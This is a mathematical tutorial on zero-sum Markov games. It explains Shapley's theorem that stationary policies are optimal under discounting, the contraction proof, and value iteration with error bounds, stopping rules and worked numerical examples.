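# Markov games: stationary optimal policies, value iteration and the control of queues and traffic

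## What is a Markov game?

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a model of several agents who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. At each step, the situation is described by a state, such as the number of packets waiting in a router's queue. Every agent chooses an action and receives a payoff, and the current state and the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. It combines the multiple players of a matrix game, which lasts only one round, with the repeated decisions of a Markov decision process, which has only one player.

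### Matrix games and their value

A game in normal form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a table that gives everyone's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each put down a coin. Row wins Column's coin if the faces match, and Column wins Row's if they differ. The table shows Row's payoffs.

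| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Column's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game, and one table is enough.

Neither action is safe for Row, because Column can play the opposite if it predicts Row's choice. Row can do better with a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each action. Suppose Row plays heads with probability p. Row's expected payoff is then 2p − 1 if Column plays heads and 1 − 2p if Column plays tails. The lower of these is −|2p − 1|, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is one half. So a fair coin flip guarantees Row an expected payoff of 0 whatever Column does. By the same arithmetic, Column can hold Row's expected payoff to 0 by flipping a fair coin.

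The number at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum matrix game has one. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, states the theorem this way: for any payoff matrix A there are mixed actions x\* for Row and y\* for Column such that

x·A·y\* ≤ x\*·A·y\* ≤ x\*·A·y

for every other mixed action x of Row and y of Column. The middle term is the value, and x\* and y\* are optimal mixed actions.

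In a general-sum game the payoffs need not be opposed, so a single number can't describe what both players can expect. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a choice of (possibly mixed) action for each player such that neither gains by changing only their own action. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the version in *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, a paper that applies stochastic games to farming, two prisoners who both confess get a penalty of 4 each. If only one confesses, that one gets 0 and the other gets 6. If both keep quiet, each gets 0.5. The equilibrium is for both to confess, because a prisoner who switches to silence alone raises their penalty from 4 to 6, even though both would prefer the outcome in which neither confesses. In a zero-sum matrix game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal mixed actions.

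### The one-player case

A Markov decision process has one player instead of two and takes place over time. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* defines the finite version by a set of states, a set of available actions in each state, a payoff r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair, and a distribution for the initial state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

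The problem is hard because an action with a good immediate payoff may lead to a bad state. The decision-maker therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) after every possible history. David Blackwell showed that when later payoffs count for less by a constant factor per step, some policy that picks one definite action for each state, regardless of the past, is optimal from every starting state. Neyman proves this in a few lines.

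### The definition, and one step of play

A Markov game puts a normal-form game in each state. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives the definition for any number of players. Its ingredients are

- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution for the initial one;
- a finite set of actions for each player, where a joint action a lists one action per player;
- a payoff rᵢ(s, a) to each player i for each state s and joint action a;
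- a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies a payoff.

A small zero-sum example comes from Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. It has two states and a discount factor of one half. In state 1 the players face this table of payments from Column to Row:

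| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3, stay in state 1 | 0, go to state 2 |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, go to state 2 | 1, stay in state 1 |

State 2 is absorbing: once play arrives there it never leaves, and every later payoff is 0.

Suppose the game is in state 1 and both players know it. Each chooses a mixed action, draws an action from it, and commits to that action without knowing the other's. If they draw top and left, Column pays Row 3. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions. In this example, the state stays at 1 with certainty. Both players learn the actions and the new state, and the next step begins. Valued from the start of the game, its payoffs are worth half as much as those of the step before.

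Vrieze (1987) points out in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* that a player has to weigh the immediate payoff against the prospects in later states. Here Column has two reasons to want a mismatch, since it costs Column nothing now and ends all future payments.

If both players flip a fair coin whenever they are in state 1, the average payment to Row per step there is (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1, and play remains in state 1 with probability ½. With a discount factor of γ = ½, Row's expected discounted total from state 1, v, satisfies v = 1 + ½ · ½ · v, so v = 4/3. With more states, the same reasoning gives one linear equation per state. Farina shows that for γ below 1 this system has exactly one solution, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where r lists the expected payoffs under the players' policies, P is the matrix of transition probabilities under those policies, and I is the identity matrix.

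The standard model assumes that the players know the payoffs and the transition probabilities. In *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019), both players also learn the current state before they choose their actions, and see each other's actions afterwards. Vrieze adds perfect recall, which means that no player forgets a past state or action. The players do not see the probabilities with which their opponent randomises. If Column plays left, Row sees that action but not whether Column had put probability 0.5 or 0.9 on it.

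Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* describes two ways to weaken these assumptions. The first lets players see only a signal of what the others did, while the state remains public. The second leaves at least one player unsure of the current state. The second change is more serious because players who disagree about the state no longer face a common game from that point on, so the usual method of solving the game state by state fails.

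### Familiar models inside the definition

A Markov game with only one state is a repeated game, because the players face the same payoff table at every step. If there is only one player, or if every other player has only one action in each state, it is a Markov decision process. If no player has a choice in any state, it is a Markov chain, in which the state changes at random under fixed probabilities.

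There is one more reduction, and much of the later theory uses it. Suppose every player but one commits to a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. The remaining player i then faces a Markov decision process. To build it, average the payoffs and the transition probabilities over what the others will do. In Farina's notation, with a₋ᵢ for the others' actions and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability of those actions in state s,

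r̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̃(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over a₋ᵢ. Take Raghavan's example again and let Column flip a fair coin forever. Top now earns Row 1.5 on average and bottom earns 0.5, and either way play stays in state 1 with probability one half. Row should always play top, which is worth 1.5/(1 − ¼) = 2. Thuijsman cites a proof by Arie Hordijk and colleagues that Row cannot beat this by remembering the past: against a fixed stationary policy, some stationary policy without randomisation is a best reply.

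The reduction requires the other players' policies to be stationary. If Column planned to play right forever after the first time Row played top, Row could not predict Column's play from the state alone, and the state in Row's decision problem would have to record whether Row had played top before. The reduction also finds only a best reply, not an equilibrium. If Row always plays top, Column loses 2 by flipping coins and so has good reason to stop.

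### How much a policy may remember

Policies fall into three nested classes. A history-dependent policy may depend on the current state and all past states and actions. A Markov policy may depend only on the current state and the time. A stationary policy may depend only on the current state, so the player uses the same mixed action on every visit to a state. A policy in any of these classes is pure if it never randomises.

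These classes of policies differ greatly in size. With ten states and two actions in each, a player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure stationary policies. Over twenty steps, the same player has 2²⁰⁰ pure Markov policies, since the choice in each state can vary with time, and far more policies that depend on history. A stationary policy can also be written as a short table and run on a device with no memory of the past, which is a large part of its appeal in engineering.

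A player can draw a complete pure policy at random before the game starts, or randomise afresh at each step. If the player has perfect recall, each method can reproduce the other's probabilities over the course of play, whatever the opponents do. Harold Kuhn proved this theorem, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite games.

### Who moves when

In the games described so far, both players choose simultaneously in every state. In a turn-based game, only one player has a real choice in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats turn-based games as a subclass of simultaneous-choice games, which it calls concurrent games.

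The order of moves can change the value of a game. For example, matching pennies becomes a turn-based game if we add states. Row chooses in a start state, the game moves to a state that records Row's choice, and Column chooses there. Column can now see Row's coin and mismatch it every time, so the value to Row drops from 0 to −1 and Column no longer needs to randomise.

Sources use different terms for turn-based games. Raghavan calls them "games of perfect information". *Strategy Complexity* gives "switching-control games" as another name, but Raghavan uses that term for a wider class, in which one player at a time controls the transitions while both may still affect the payoffs.

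### Adding up the payoffs

A play of the game produces a stream of payoffs, and the players need some way of comparing streams. There are three common ones.

A finite-horizon game ends after a known number of steps, and a player's payoff is the sum or average of the payoffs from those steps. Good play usually depends on how much time is left, so Markov policies are the natural class, and stationary ones typically do worse. Renault gives a one-player example with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which a patient enough player should alternate between two states forever if the game never ends. When the game has a known end, the same player should alternate until three or four steps before it and then leave for a short run of better payoffs.

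In a discounted game, play goes on forever and the payoff at step n is multiplied by a weight of γⁿ⁻¹. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the total payoff is always finite. Thuijsman interprets discounting by γ as an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 5.3% per step when γ is 0.95. Many authors multiply the total by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as a single payoff, without changing which policies are best. Renault and Sorin write λ for 1 − γ, so a patient player has λ near 0 and γ near 1.

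The third criterion is the average payoff, the long-run mean per step. Payoffs in any finite stretch of play do not affect it. For example, if the payoff is 0 for the first hundred steps and 1 forever after, the average payoff is 1. The discounted payoff, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single step, is γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and less than 0.00003 for γ = 0.9.

Unlike a discounted sum, the running mean of the payoffs may never settle. In a one-player example by Neyman, the player earns 1s and 0s in alternating blocks, each so much longer than everything before it that the running mean keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. An early coin toss decides whether the blocks of 1s fall in the odd or the even positions. The expected payoff at almost every step is then one half, so the long-run mean of the expected payoffs is also one half. Yet in every play the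 running mean keeps returning close to 0, and a player who judges each play by the lower limit of its running mean gets 0. The average payoff can therefore be defined in different ways. Thuijsman takes the lower limit of the averaged expected payoffs, a deliberately pessimistic choice, and notes that the upper and lower limits agree when all players use stationary policies.

### Shapley's original version

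Shapley's paper had no discount factor in its main model. In its place, as Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets it out, every combination of state and actions carried a positive probability that the game would stop there and then. Payoffs simply accumulated until it did. Let s be the smallest of these stopping probabilities and M the largest payoff in absolute size. The chance that play survives n steps is at most (1 − s)ⁿ, so the expected total can never exceed

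M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

A chance of ending after each step has the same effect as discounting. Suppose we remove the discount factor γ from a discounted game and instead let the game end after each step with probability 1 − γ. A player then collects the payoff of step n only if the game has not ended after any of the first n − 1 steps. This happens with probability γⁿ⁻¹, which is the weight that discounting gives to that payoff. So for any choice of policies, the expected total payoff in the new game equals the expected discounted total in the original. In Raghavan's example, γ = ½ means that a coin flip after each step decides whether play continues. The bound M/s is 3/½ = 6, which is the total Row would collect on average if both players always chose top and left.

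Shapley's version is slightly more general than a discounted game, since the stopping probability may vary with the state and the actions, and Vrieze accordingly treats discounted games as a special case of it. To convert Shapley's version into an ordinary discounted game with the same expected totals, set γ = 1 − s, divide every transition probability by γ, and send the leftover probability to an additional absorbing state that pays 0. Later authors mostly work with the discounted form, and Raghavan remarks that the analysis is equivalent.

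The stopping version gives γ a meaning even when there is no interest rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the game lasts a hundred steps on average, but the players never know which step will be the last. However long they have already played, the expected number of remaining steps is the same, so elapsed time gives them no reason to change their behaviour. Shapley proved that in the two-player zero-sum case both players have optimal stationary policies.

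## Why is a stationary policy enough in a discounted zero-sum game?

Shapley's theorem covers zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. Such a game has a value v(s) from every starting state s. Row has a policy that guarantees an expected discounted total of at least v(s) whatever Column does, and Column has a policy that holds Row to at most v(s) whatever Row does. Both policies can be stationary, and the same pair works from every starting state.

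Informally, we can expect a stationary policy to be enough because whenever play reaches state s, the payoffs from then on are those of a new game starting in s, multiplied by a constant. As the stopping version shows, neither the elapsed time nor the route to s gives the players a reason to change their behaviour.

This is not a proof, because it assumes that the game has a value. Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many pure policies, but here a policy can respond differently to each of infinitely many histories. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) points out that the space of policies has infinitely many dimensions and that the usual existence theorem does not apply to it. Shapley solved this problem by breaking the infinite game into one-step games, each of which von Neumann's theorem covers.

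### The Shapley operator

Start with a guess f at the value of every state, one number per state. The guess turns each state into a matrix game. If Row plays a and Column plays b in state s, the entry is

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · f(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the immediate payoff to Row plus the discounted expected value, according to f, of what follows. The resulting matrix game is the stage game at s under f. The Shapley operator T replaces f(s) by the value of that stage game:

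(Tf)(s) = val[ r(s, ·, ·) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, ·, ·) · f(s′) ].

In Raghavan's two-state example, γ is ½ and state 2 is worth 0, so only the guess for state 1 matters. If that guess is f, the stage game in state 1 is

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3 + f/2 | 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 0 | 1 + f/2 |

A table with positive numbers a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value ab/(a + b). Row guarantees this amount by playing top with probability b/(a + b), which gives the same expected payoff against either column. With f = 0 the value is ¾, the value of the game if it lasted only one step.

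This operation should leave a correct guess unchanged, so the values of the states should satisfy Tv = v. The rest of the proof shows that this equation has exactly one solution, and that the solution is the value of the game.

### The operator shrinks distances

If the corresponding entries of two matrix games A and B of the same shape differ by at most d, then the values of the games also differ by at most d. A mixed action that is optimal for Row in A guarantees Row at least val(A) in that game. Each entry of B is at least the corresponding entry of A minus d, so the same mixed action guarantees at least val(A) − d in B. Therefore val(B) ≥ val(A) − d, and swapping A and B gives val(A) ≥ val(B) − d.

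Now take two guesses f and g, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. At each state, the stage games under f and g have the same immediate payoffs. Their entries differ only by γ times a weighted average of the gaps f(s′) − g(s′). The weights are probabilities, so the average is at most d in size and the entries differ by at most γd. By the previous paragraph, the values do too:

max |(Tf)(s) − (Tg)(s)| ≤ γ · max |f(s) − g(s)|,

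with both maxima over all states. A map with this property is a contraction. In Raghavan's example, the guesses 0 and ¾ are 0.75 apart. T sends them to ¾ and 297/304, which are only about 0.23 apart, within the bound of 0.375.

### There is exactly one fixed point

Apply T over and over, starting from any guess. If the first application moves the guess by c, the second moves it by at most γc, the third by at most γ²c, and so on. These movements add up to at most c/(1 − γ), so the guesses converge to some limit v. Since T is continuous, Tv = v. If w were another fixed point, the distance between v and w would be at most γ times itself, and because γ is below 1 that distance must be 0. (The same repetition, known as value iteration, is also a way to compute v.)

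For Raghavan's game the equation Tv = v becomes v = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2)/(4 + v), which simplifies to 3v² + 8v − 12 = 0. The solution is v = (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.07. The quadratic also has a negative root, but that root makes the bottom-right entry of the stage game negative, and ab/(a + b) is then not the value of the stage game.

### The fixed point is the value of the game

It remains to connect v, which so far only solves an equation, to actual play. Let Row use this stationary policy: in each state s, play a mixed action that is optimal in the stage game at s under v. Suppose play is in state sₙ at step n. Column may remember every past state and action and may use them in any way at all. But all that Column can do at this step is choose an action, perhaps at random, and Row's mixed action guarantees at least v(sₙ) in the stage game against every such choice. Writing rₙ for the payoff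 at step n and E for an expected value,

E[ rₙ + γ v(sₙ₊₁) | history ] ≥ v(sₙ).

Multiply this by γⁿ⁻¹, average over the possible histories, and add up the inequalities for steps 1 to N. The terms for the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N ] ≥ v(s₁) − γᴺ E[ v(s_N₊₁) ].

With finitely many states v is bounded, so the last term goes to 0 as N grows, and Row therefore guarantees v(s₁). The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that Column can hold Row to v(s₁) by playing optimally in each stage game. So v(s₁) is the value and both policies are optimal. This short argument comes from Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games*. Shapley's version, which Kalogiannis follows, stops the game at a distant step and gives Row a final bonus equal to the expected v of the next state. With the bonus, the policy guarantees v exactly, and the bonus matters less the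 later the game stops.

In Raghavan's example, Row's optimal policy is to play top with probability (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303, whenever the game is in state 1. If Column always plays left, Row's expected total is 3 · 0.303/(1 − 0.303/2), or about 1.07. If Column always plays right, it is 0.697/(1 − 0.697/2), again about 1.07. If Row looked only at the immediate payoffs, Row would play top with probability ¼, the optimal choice in a one-step game. Column could then hold Row to 0.86 by always playing left.

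Sorin shows that if a player's mixed action in each state falls short of the stage game's value by at most ε, the policy falls short of the game's value by at most ε/(1 − γ).

Vrieze also proves the theorem by optimisation, without the contraction argument. The variables are a number v(s) for each state s and a stationary policy for Column. The constraints require Column's mixed action in each state to keep every row of the stage game under v to at most v(s). Any v that satisfies the constraints is an upper limit on Row's payoff that Column can enforce. Vrieze minimises the sum of the v(s) subject to them, and uses the standard conditions for a minimum to construct a policy with which Row guarantees the same numbers. The constraints multiply Column's probabilities by the unknown values, so the problem isn't linear, but every local minimum is a global one.

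### What memory can and cannot do

Column gains nothing from memory because Row randomises independently at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Column can see that state, so knowing the past doesn't help it predict Row's next action.

Vrieze shows that if Row's policy is stationary, Column can do as well by remembering only the starting state and the time as by remembering the whole history. Given any history-dependent policy for Column, Vrieze constructs a simpler one. For each starting state, time and current state, the new policy plays each action with the probability that the original policy chooses it, averaged over the histories that lead there. By induction over time, both policies give the same probability of being in each state at every step, so the expected payoff at every step is also the same.

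Row also can't use memory to guarantee more than v, because Column's stationary policy holds Row to v whatever Row remembers. But memory can help against an opponent who plays badly. If Column makes every choice in Raghavan's game by flipping a fair coin, Row's optimal policy still earns about 1.07, while always playing top earns 2. If Row doesn't know Column's policy in advance, Row would have to watch past play to spot this opportunity. Acting on it would be risky, because Column can punish Row for always playing top. A policy that is optimal in Shapley's sense gives the best guarantee, but it may earn much less than the best reply to a particular opponent.

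### One value, possibly many optimal policies

The value is unique because T has only one fixed point, but there may be more than one optimal policy. For example, if every action in some state gives Row a reward of 1 and play never leaves that state, its value is 1/(1 − γ) and all policies are optimal there.

According to Vrieze, a stationary policy is optimal from all starting states exactly when its mixed action in each state is optimal in the stage game under v. The choices in different states are independent, so a player can follow one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest. If Row's mixed action in some state s were not optimal in the stage game, Column could hold Row below v(s) there by replying to it once and playing optimally afterwards. In Raghavan's game, the stage game in state 1 has only one optimal mixed action for each player, so each player has only one optimal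 stationary policy.

Shapley's theorem shows that a player never needs memory to play optimally, but policies that use memory can also be optimal. For instance, a player with two optimal mixed actions in the same state may alternate between them.

### Why the players may have to randomise

A Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises. Neyman notes that this does not carry over to zero-sum games, although the contraction does. A lone decision-maker's expected payoff from a mixed action is an average of the payoffs from pure actions, so the best pure action does at least as well. In a game, Row wants to maximise the worst-case payoff over Column's replies. Different replies are worst for different actions, so mixing can give Row a better worst case than any pure action.

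In Raghavan's game, Row guarantees only 0 by always playing top or always playing bottom. Memory doesn't improve a pure policy, because a Column who knows the policy can predict Row's first action and play the opposite, which ends the payments before Row receives any. If Row instead draws top or bottom at random at the start and sticks to it, Column learns the choice after one match and mismatches at the next step, so Row can guarantee only ¾, the value of the one-step game. Row needs a fresh draw at each step to guarantee 1.07.

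In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so the stage game there has a single row or a single column. Its value is its smallest or largest entry, respectively, and the player with the choice can pick that entry without randomising. The rest of Shapley's proof is unchanged, so both players have optimal policies that are stationary and pure. If a game also has states where both players have a choice, they still don't need to randomise in the states where only one does.

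Suppose we change Raghavan's game so that one player must reveal their action before the other chooses, within the same step. If Row goes first, Column always mismatches and the value is 0. If Column goes first, Row always matches, so Column loses less by choosing right, and v = 1 + v/2 gives a value of 2. The simultaneous game has a value between 0 and 2, and it is the only one of the three in which the players benefit from randomising.

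Vrieze also extends a theorem on matrix games by Shapley and Snow to show that players can find optimal policies from square submatrices of the stage games. A player therefore never has to mix over more actions in a state than the opponent has there. If the opponent has only one action in a state, the player doesn't need to mix there, as in the turn-based case.

### What happens without the assumptions

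The proof uses discounting to make T a contraction and to make the leftover term γᴺ E[v(s_N₊₁)] vanish. With γ = 1, T never increases distances, but it may not shrink them. For example, in a game with one state, no choices and a payoff of 1 at each step, T adds 1 to every guess and so has no fixed point. If the payoff is 0 instead, T leaves every guess unchanged, so every number is a fixed point. A positive chance of stopping at every step, as in Shapley's original model, can replace the discount factor. With average payoffs and no such chance, stationary policies may no longer be enough. In *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, Vrieze points to the Big Match, a game in which memory is indispensable.

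Both players must also know the current state when they choose, because otherwise past observations can help them infer it. Suppose a coin flip fixes one of two states forever, and a lone player who cannot see the state has two actions. One action gives a payoff of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, every policy that ignores the past has an expected discounted total of 5. A player who tries one action, sees the payoff and then always chooses the better action has an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The players do not need to see each other's past actions. The optimal policies never use them, and since these policies guarantee the value against opponents who see everything, they also guarantee it against opponents who see less.

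Every stage game has a value when the action sets are finite, but some games with infinite action sets have none. If each player names a whole number and the larger one wins, either player can respond to any mixed action of the other with a number large enough to win almost every time. Sorin gives conditions that avoid this problem when there are finitely many states. For example, one player's action set can be infinite if it is compact (a closed interval, say) and the payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with that player's action.

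The proof works almost word for word with a countably infinite set of states, provided that each state has finitely many actions and payoffs are bounded. Unbounded payoffs need more care. They arise when a queue has no maximum length and each waiting packet adds to the cost. Vrieze describes an approach by Jan van der Wal that measures distances between guesses relative to a weight for each state. The payoff in a state must be at most a constant times its weight, and the discounted expected weight of the next state must be at most β times the current weight for some β below 1. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a queue of n packets grows by at most one packet per step, the weight n + 10 works with β = 0.99, since 0.9(n + 11) ≤ 0.99(n + 10). Vrieze adds that the proof extends to games in which the time between decisions is random, as the time between arrivals at a queue often is.

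Without the zero-sum assumption, a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and T is no longer well defined.

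## How does value iteration find the value, and how fast?

Value iteration applies the Shapley operator T repeatedly until the guesses are accurate enough. For a zero-sum game with discount factor γ and a chosen accuracy d, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting guess f₀(s) for every state s, for instance 0 everywhere, and set n = 1.
2. For every state s, fill in the stage game under fₙ₋₁, whose entries are the immediate payoff plus the discounted expected value of fₙ₋₁ at the next state.
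3. Solve each stage game. Its value is the new guess fₙ(s). Keep the optimal mixed actions as well.
4. Let c be the largest change in any state, max |fₙ(s) − fₙ₋₁(s)|. If c ≤ (1 − γ)d/γ, stop. Otherwise add 1 to n and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, fₙ is within d of the value in every state. The mixed actions from the last round give each player a stationary policy whose guarantee is within 2d of the best that player can guarantee.

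### Solving the stage games

A formula is enough for a two-by-two table. For larger ones, step 3 uses a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Write A(a, b) for the entries of the stage game. Row's unknowns are the probabilities x(a) and the payoff z that they guarantee:

maximise z

subject to Σ x(a) · A(a, b) ≥ z for every action b of Column,

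Σ x(a) = 1, and x(a) ≥ 0 for every action a of Row.

Column's program is to minimise z subject to Σ y(b) · A(a, b) ≤ z for every action a of Row, where y(b) is the probability that Column plays b. Both programs have the same optimal z, which is the value of the stage game.

Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, count the operations and linear programs in one round. With S states, A actions for Row and B for Column, filling in the tables takes on the order of S²AB operations, because each entry averages over up to S next states. The round then requires solving S linear programs. With 1,000 states and ten actions per player, one round takes about 100 million multiplications and a thousand linear programs with 11 unknowns each.

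In practice, a solver finds each value only to within some small error δ. Each round multiplies the accumulated error by at most γ and adds at most δ, so the total never exceeds δ/(1 − γ).

### The finite-horizon form

If f₀ = 0, then fₙ(s) is the value of the game that starts in s and lasts exactly n steps. Round 1 solves the last step on its own, round 2 solves the step before it, and so on. This is backward induction, which Farina gives as the standard method for games with a known horizon. Solving a game of H steps takes H rounds and requires keeping the mixed actions from all of them, because with n steps to go, each player uses the mixed action from round n. The sum has finitely many terms, so γ may equal 1. If the game ends with a final payment that depends on the state, that payment replaces f₀.

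If f₀ has a property and each iteration preserves it, then every fₙ has that property, and often the limit does too. We can therefore use value iteration to prove results about queues as well as to compute the value.

### How many rounds are enough?

Suppose every payoff lies between −M and M. The value of the infinite game is then at most M/(1 − γ) in size, so the starting guess of 0 is at most that far off. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After n rounds,

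max |fₙ(s) − v(s)| ≤ γⁿM/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is also the most that the players could still win or lose after step n. No better bound holds for all games, because the error is exactly γⁿM/(1 − γ) in a game with a single state, no choices and a payoff of M at every step.

With M = 1, γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, we need 10 · 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which first holds after n = 66 iterations. The number of iterations rises steeply as the players become more patient, that is, as γ approaches 1.

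| Discount factor | Rounds that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 (M = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

At γ = 0.9, each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 more rounds. Farina notes that solving the game approximately is tractable as long as γ stays bounded away from 1, while the complexity of solving it exactly is a harder question. With average payoffs there is no discount factor to shrink the error, so proving convergence needs a different argument.

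### When to stop

The bound above assumes the worst about the game. The guesses themselves usually give a better one. Let c be the largest change in round n. Since fₙ = Tfₙ₋₁ and v = Tv, the distance from fₙ to v is at most γ times the distance from fₙ₋₁ to v, and that distance is at most c plus the distance from fₙ to v. Writing D for the distance from fₙ to v, we have D ≤ γ(c + D), and so

max |fₙ(s) − v(s)| ≤ γc/(1 − γ).

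The test in step 4 comes from this. When γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a round that changes no guess by more than 0.01 may still leave an error of 0.99.

We can also bound the value separately from above and below, as van der Wal does in *The method of successive approximations for the discounted Markov game*. One such pair of bounds uses the smallest signed change l and the largest signed change u across all states in round n. Adding a constant k to every guess adds γk to every stage game's value, so the next round's changes lie between γl and γu, and the following round's lie between γ²l and γ²u. Summing the changes over all later rounds shows that v(s) lies between fₙ(s) + γl/(1 − γ) and fₙ(s) + γu/(1 − γ). If all states change by the same amount, the two bounds are equal and give the exact value.

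### How good are the policies?

Accurate values do not guarantee equally good policies. Suppose f is within e of v in every state, and Row plays a mixed action in each state that is optimal in the stage game under f. Call this policy x, and let w(s) be the expected total that it guarantees from s, which is what Row gets against Column's best reply. Let Tₓ be the operator that holds Row's mixed actions fixed and lets only Column choose. Tₓ belongs to a one-player problem, so it also shrinks distances by the factor γ, and its fixed point is w. Because x is optimal under f, Tₓf = Tf. Therefore

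v − w = (Tv − Tf) + (Tₓf − Tₓw).

The first bracket is at most γe. The second is at most γ times the distance between f and w, and this distance is at most e + L, where L is Row's largest loss, max (v(s) − w(s)). So L ≤ γe + γ(e + L), which gives

L ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ).

The same bound holds for Column. At γ = 0.9 the loss can be up to 18 times the error in the values. With M = 1, guaranteeing policies that lose at most 0.01 therefore takes 93 rounds instead of 66.

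Badger and colleagues get a tighter bound on the loss by working directly from the gap c instead of estimating e first. Let x now be Row's policy from round n, which is optimal in the stage games under fₙ₋₁. Both T and Tₓ turn fₙ₋₁ into fₙ, so by the argument for the stopping rule, v and w are both within γc/(1 − γ) of fₙ, and hence within 2γc/(1 − γ) of each other. At γ = 0.9 this is 18c, whereas bounding e by γc/(1 − γ) and then applying the previous bound would give 162c.

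### A worked example

Consider a game with one live state and γ = ½. The table shows Column's payments to Row.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 2, play continues | 0, play ends |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, play ends | 1, play ends |

Under a guess f, the stage game has 2 + f/2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the formula ab/(a + b), its value is

Tf = (2 + f/2)/(3 + f/2) = (4 + f)/(6 + f),

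and Row's optimal probability of playing top is 1/(3 + f/2). Value iteration from 0 gives these results:

| Round | Guess | Probability of top | Error bound set in advance, 4/2ⁿ | Error bound from the last change | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.6667 | 0.3333 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 7/10 = 0.7000 | 0.3000 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 47/67 ≈ 0.7015 | 0.2985 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.00007 |
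| 4 | 315/449 ≈ 0.7016 | 0.2984 | 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.000003 |

The limit solves v = (4 + v)/(6 + v), or v² + 5v − 4 = 0, so v = (√41 − 5)/2 ≈ 0.70156. The row player plays top with probability about 0.298. For an accuracy of 0.0001, the bound set in advance requires 16 rounds, but the stopping rule ends the calculation after four.

The error falls by a factor of about 22 per round, although γ guarantees only a factor of 2. An error in f affects the stage game only through the top-left entry. Optimal play reaches that entry with probability 0.298² ≈ 0.089, and discounting halves the effect, so about 4.5% of the error remains after each round. In general, value iteration is fast when optimal play is likely to end the game soon, even if γ is close to 1.

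Value iteration also produces good policies early on. In round 2, Row plays top with probability 0.3. Keeping to that forever would give Row 0.7 against a Column who always plays right and about 0.706 against one who always plays left, so at worst Row gets only 0.0016 less than the game's value.

### Stopping and discount factors that vary

A recent extension lets the players end the game themselves. In the model of Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, both players decide at each step whether to stop, and the discount factor depends on the current state. If Row stops in state s, Row receives g₁(s), and if Column stops first, Row receives g₂(s). Value iteration needs one change:

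(Tf)(s) = max{ min{ value of the stage game at s under f, g₂(s) }, g₁(s) }.

Column stops rather than concede more than g₂(s), and Row stops rather than accept less than g₁(s). Applying the same limits to two numbers never moves them further apart, so T is still a contraction when payoffs are bounded, but the largest discount factor replaces γ. For unbounded payoffs, Feng and Guo measure distances relative to a weight for each state.

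Their example is a contract between a client, who submits tasks, and a provider, who processes them. The state is the number of unfinished tasks, which has no upper limit. The client can submit tasks faster, the provider can add capacity, and either can end the contract. The discount factor rises with the backlog from 0.80 towards 0.92. With seven or more unfinished tasks, the termination payment is the same whoever ends the contract. This fixes the value in those states, so only the values for states 0 to 6 have to be computed.

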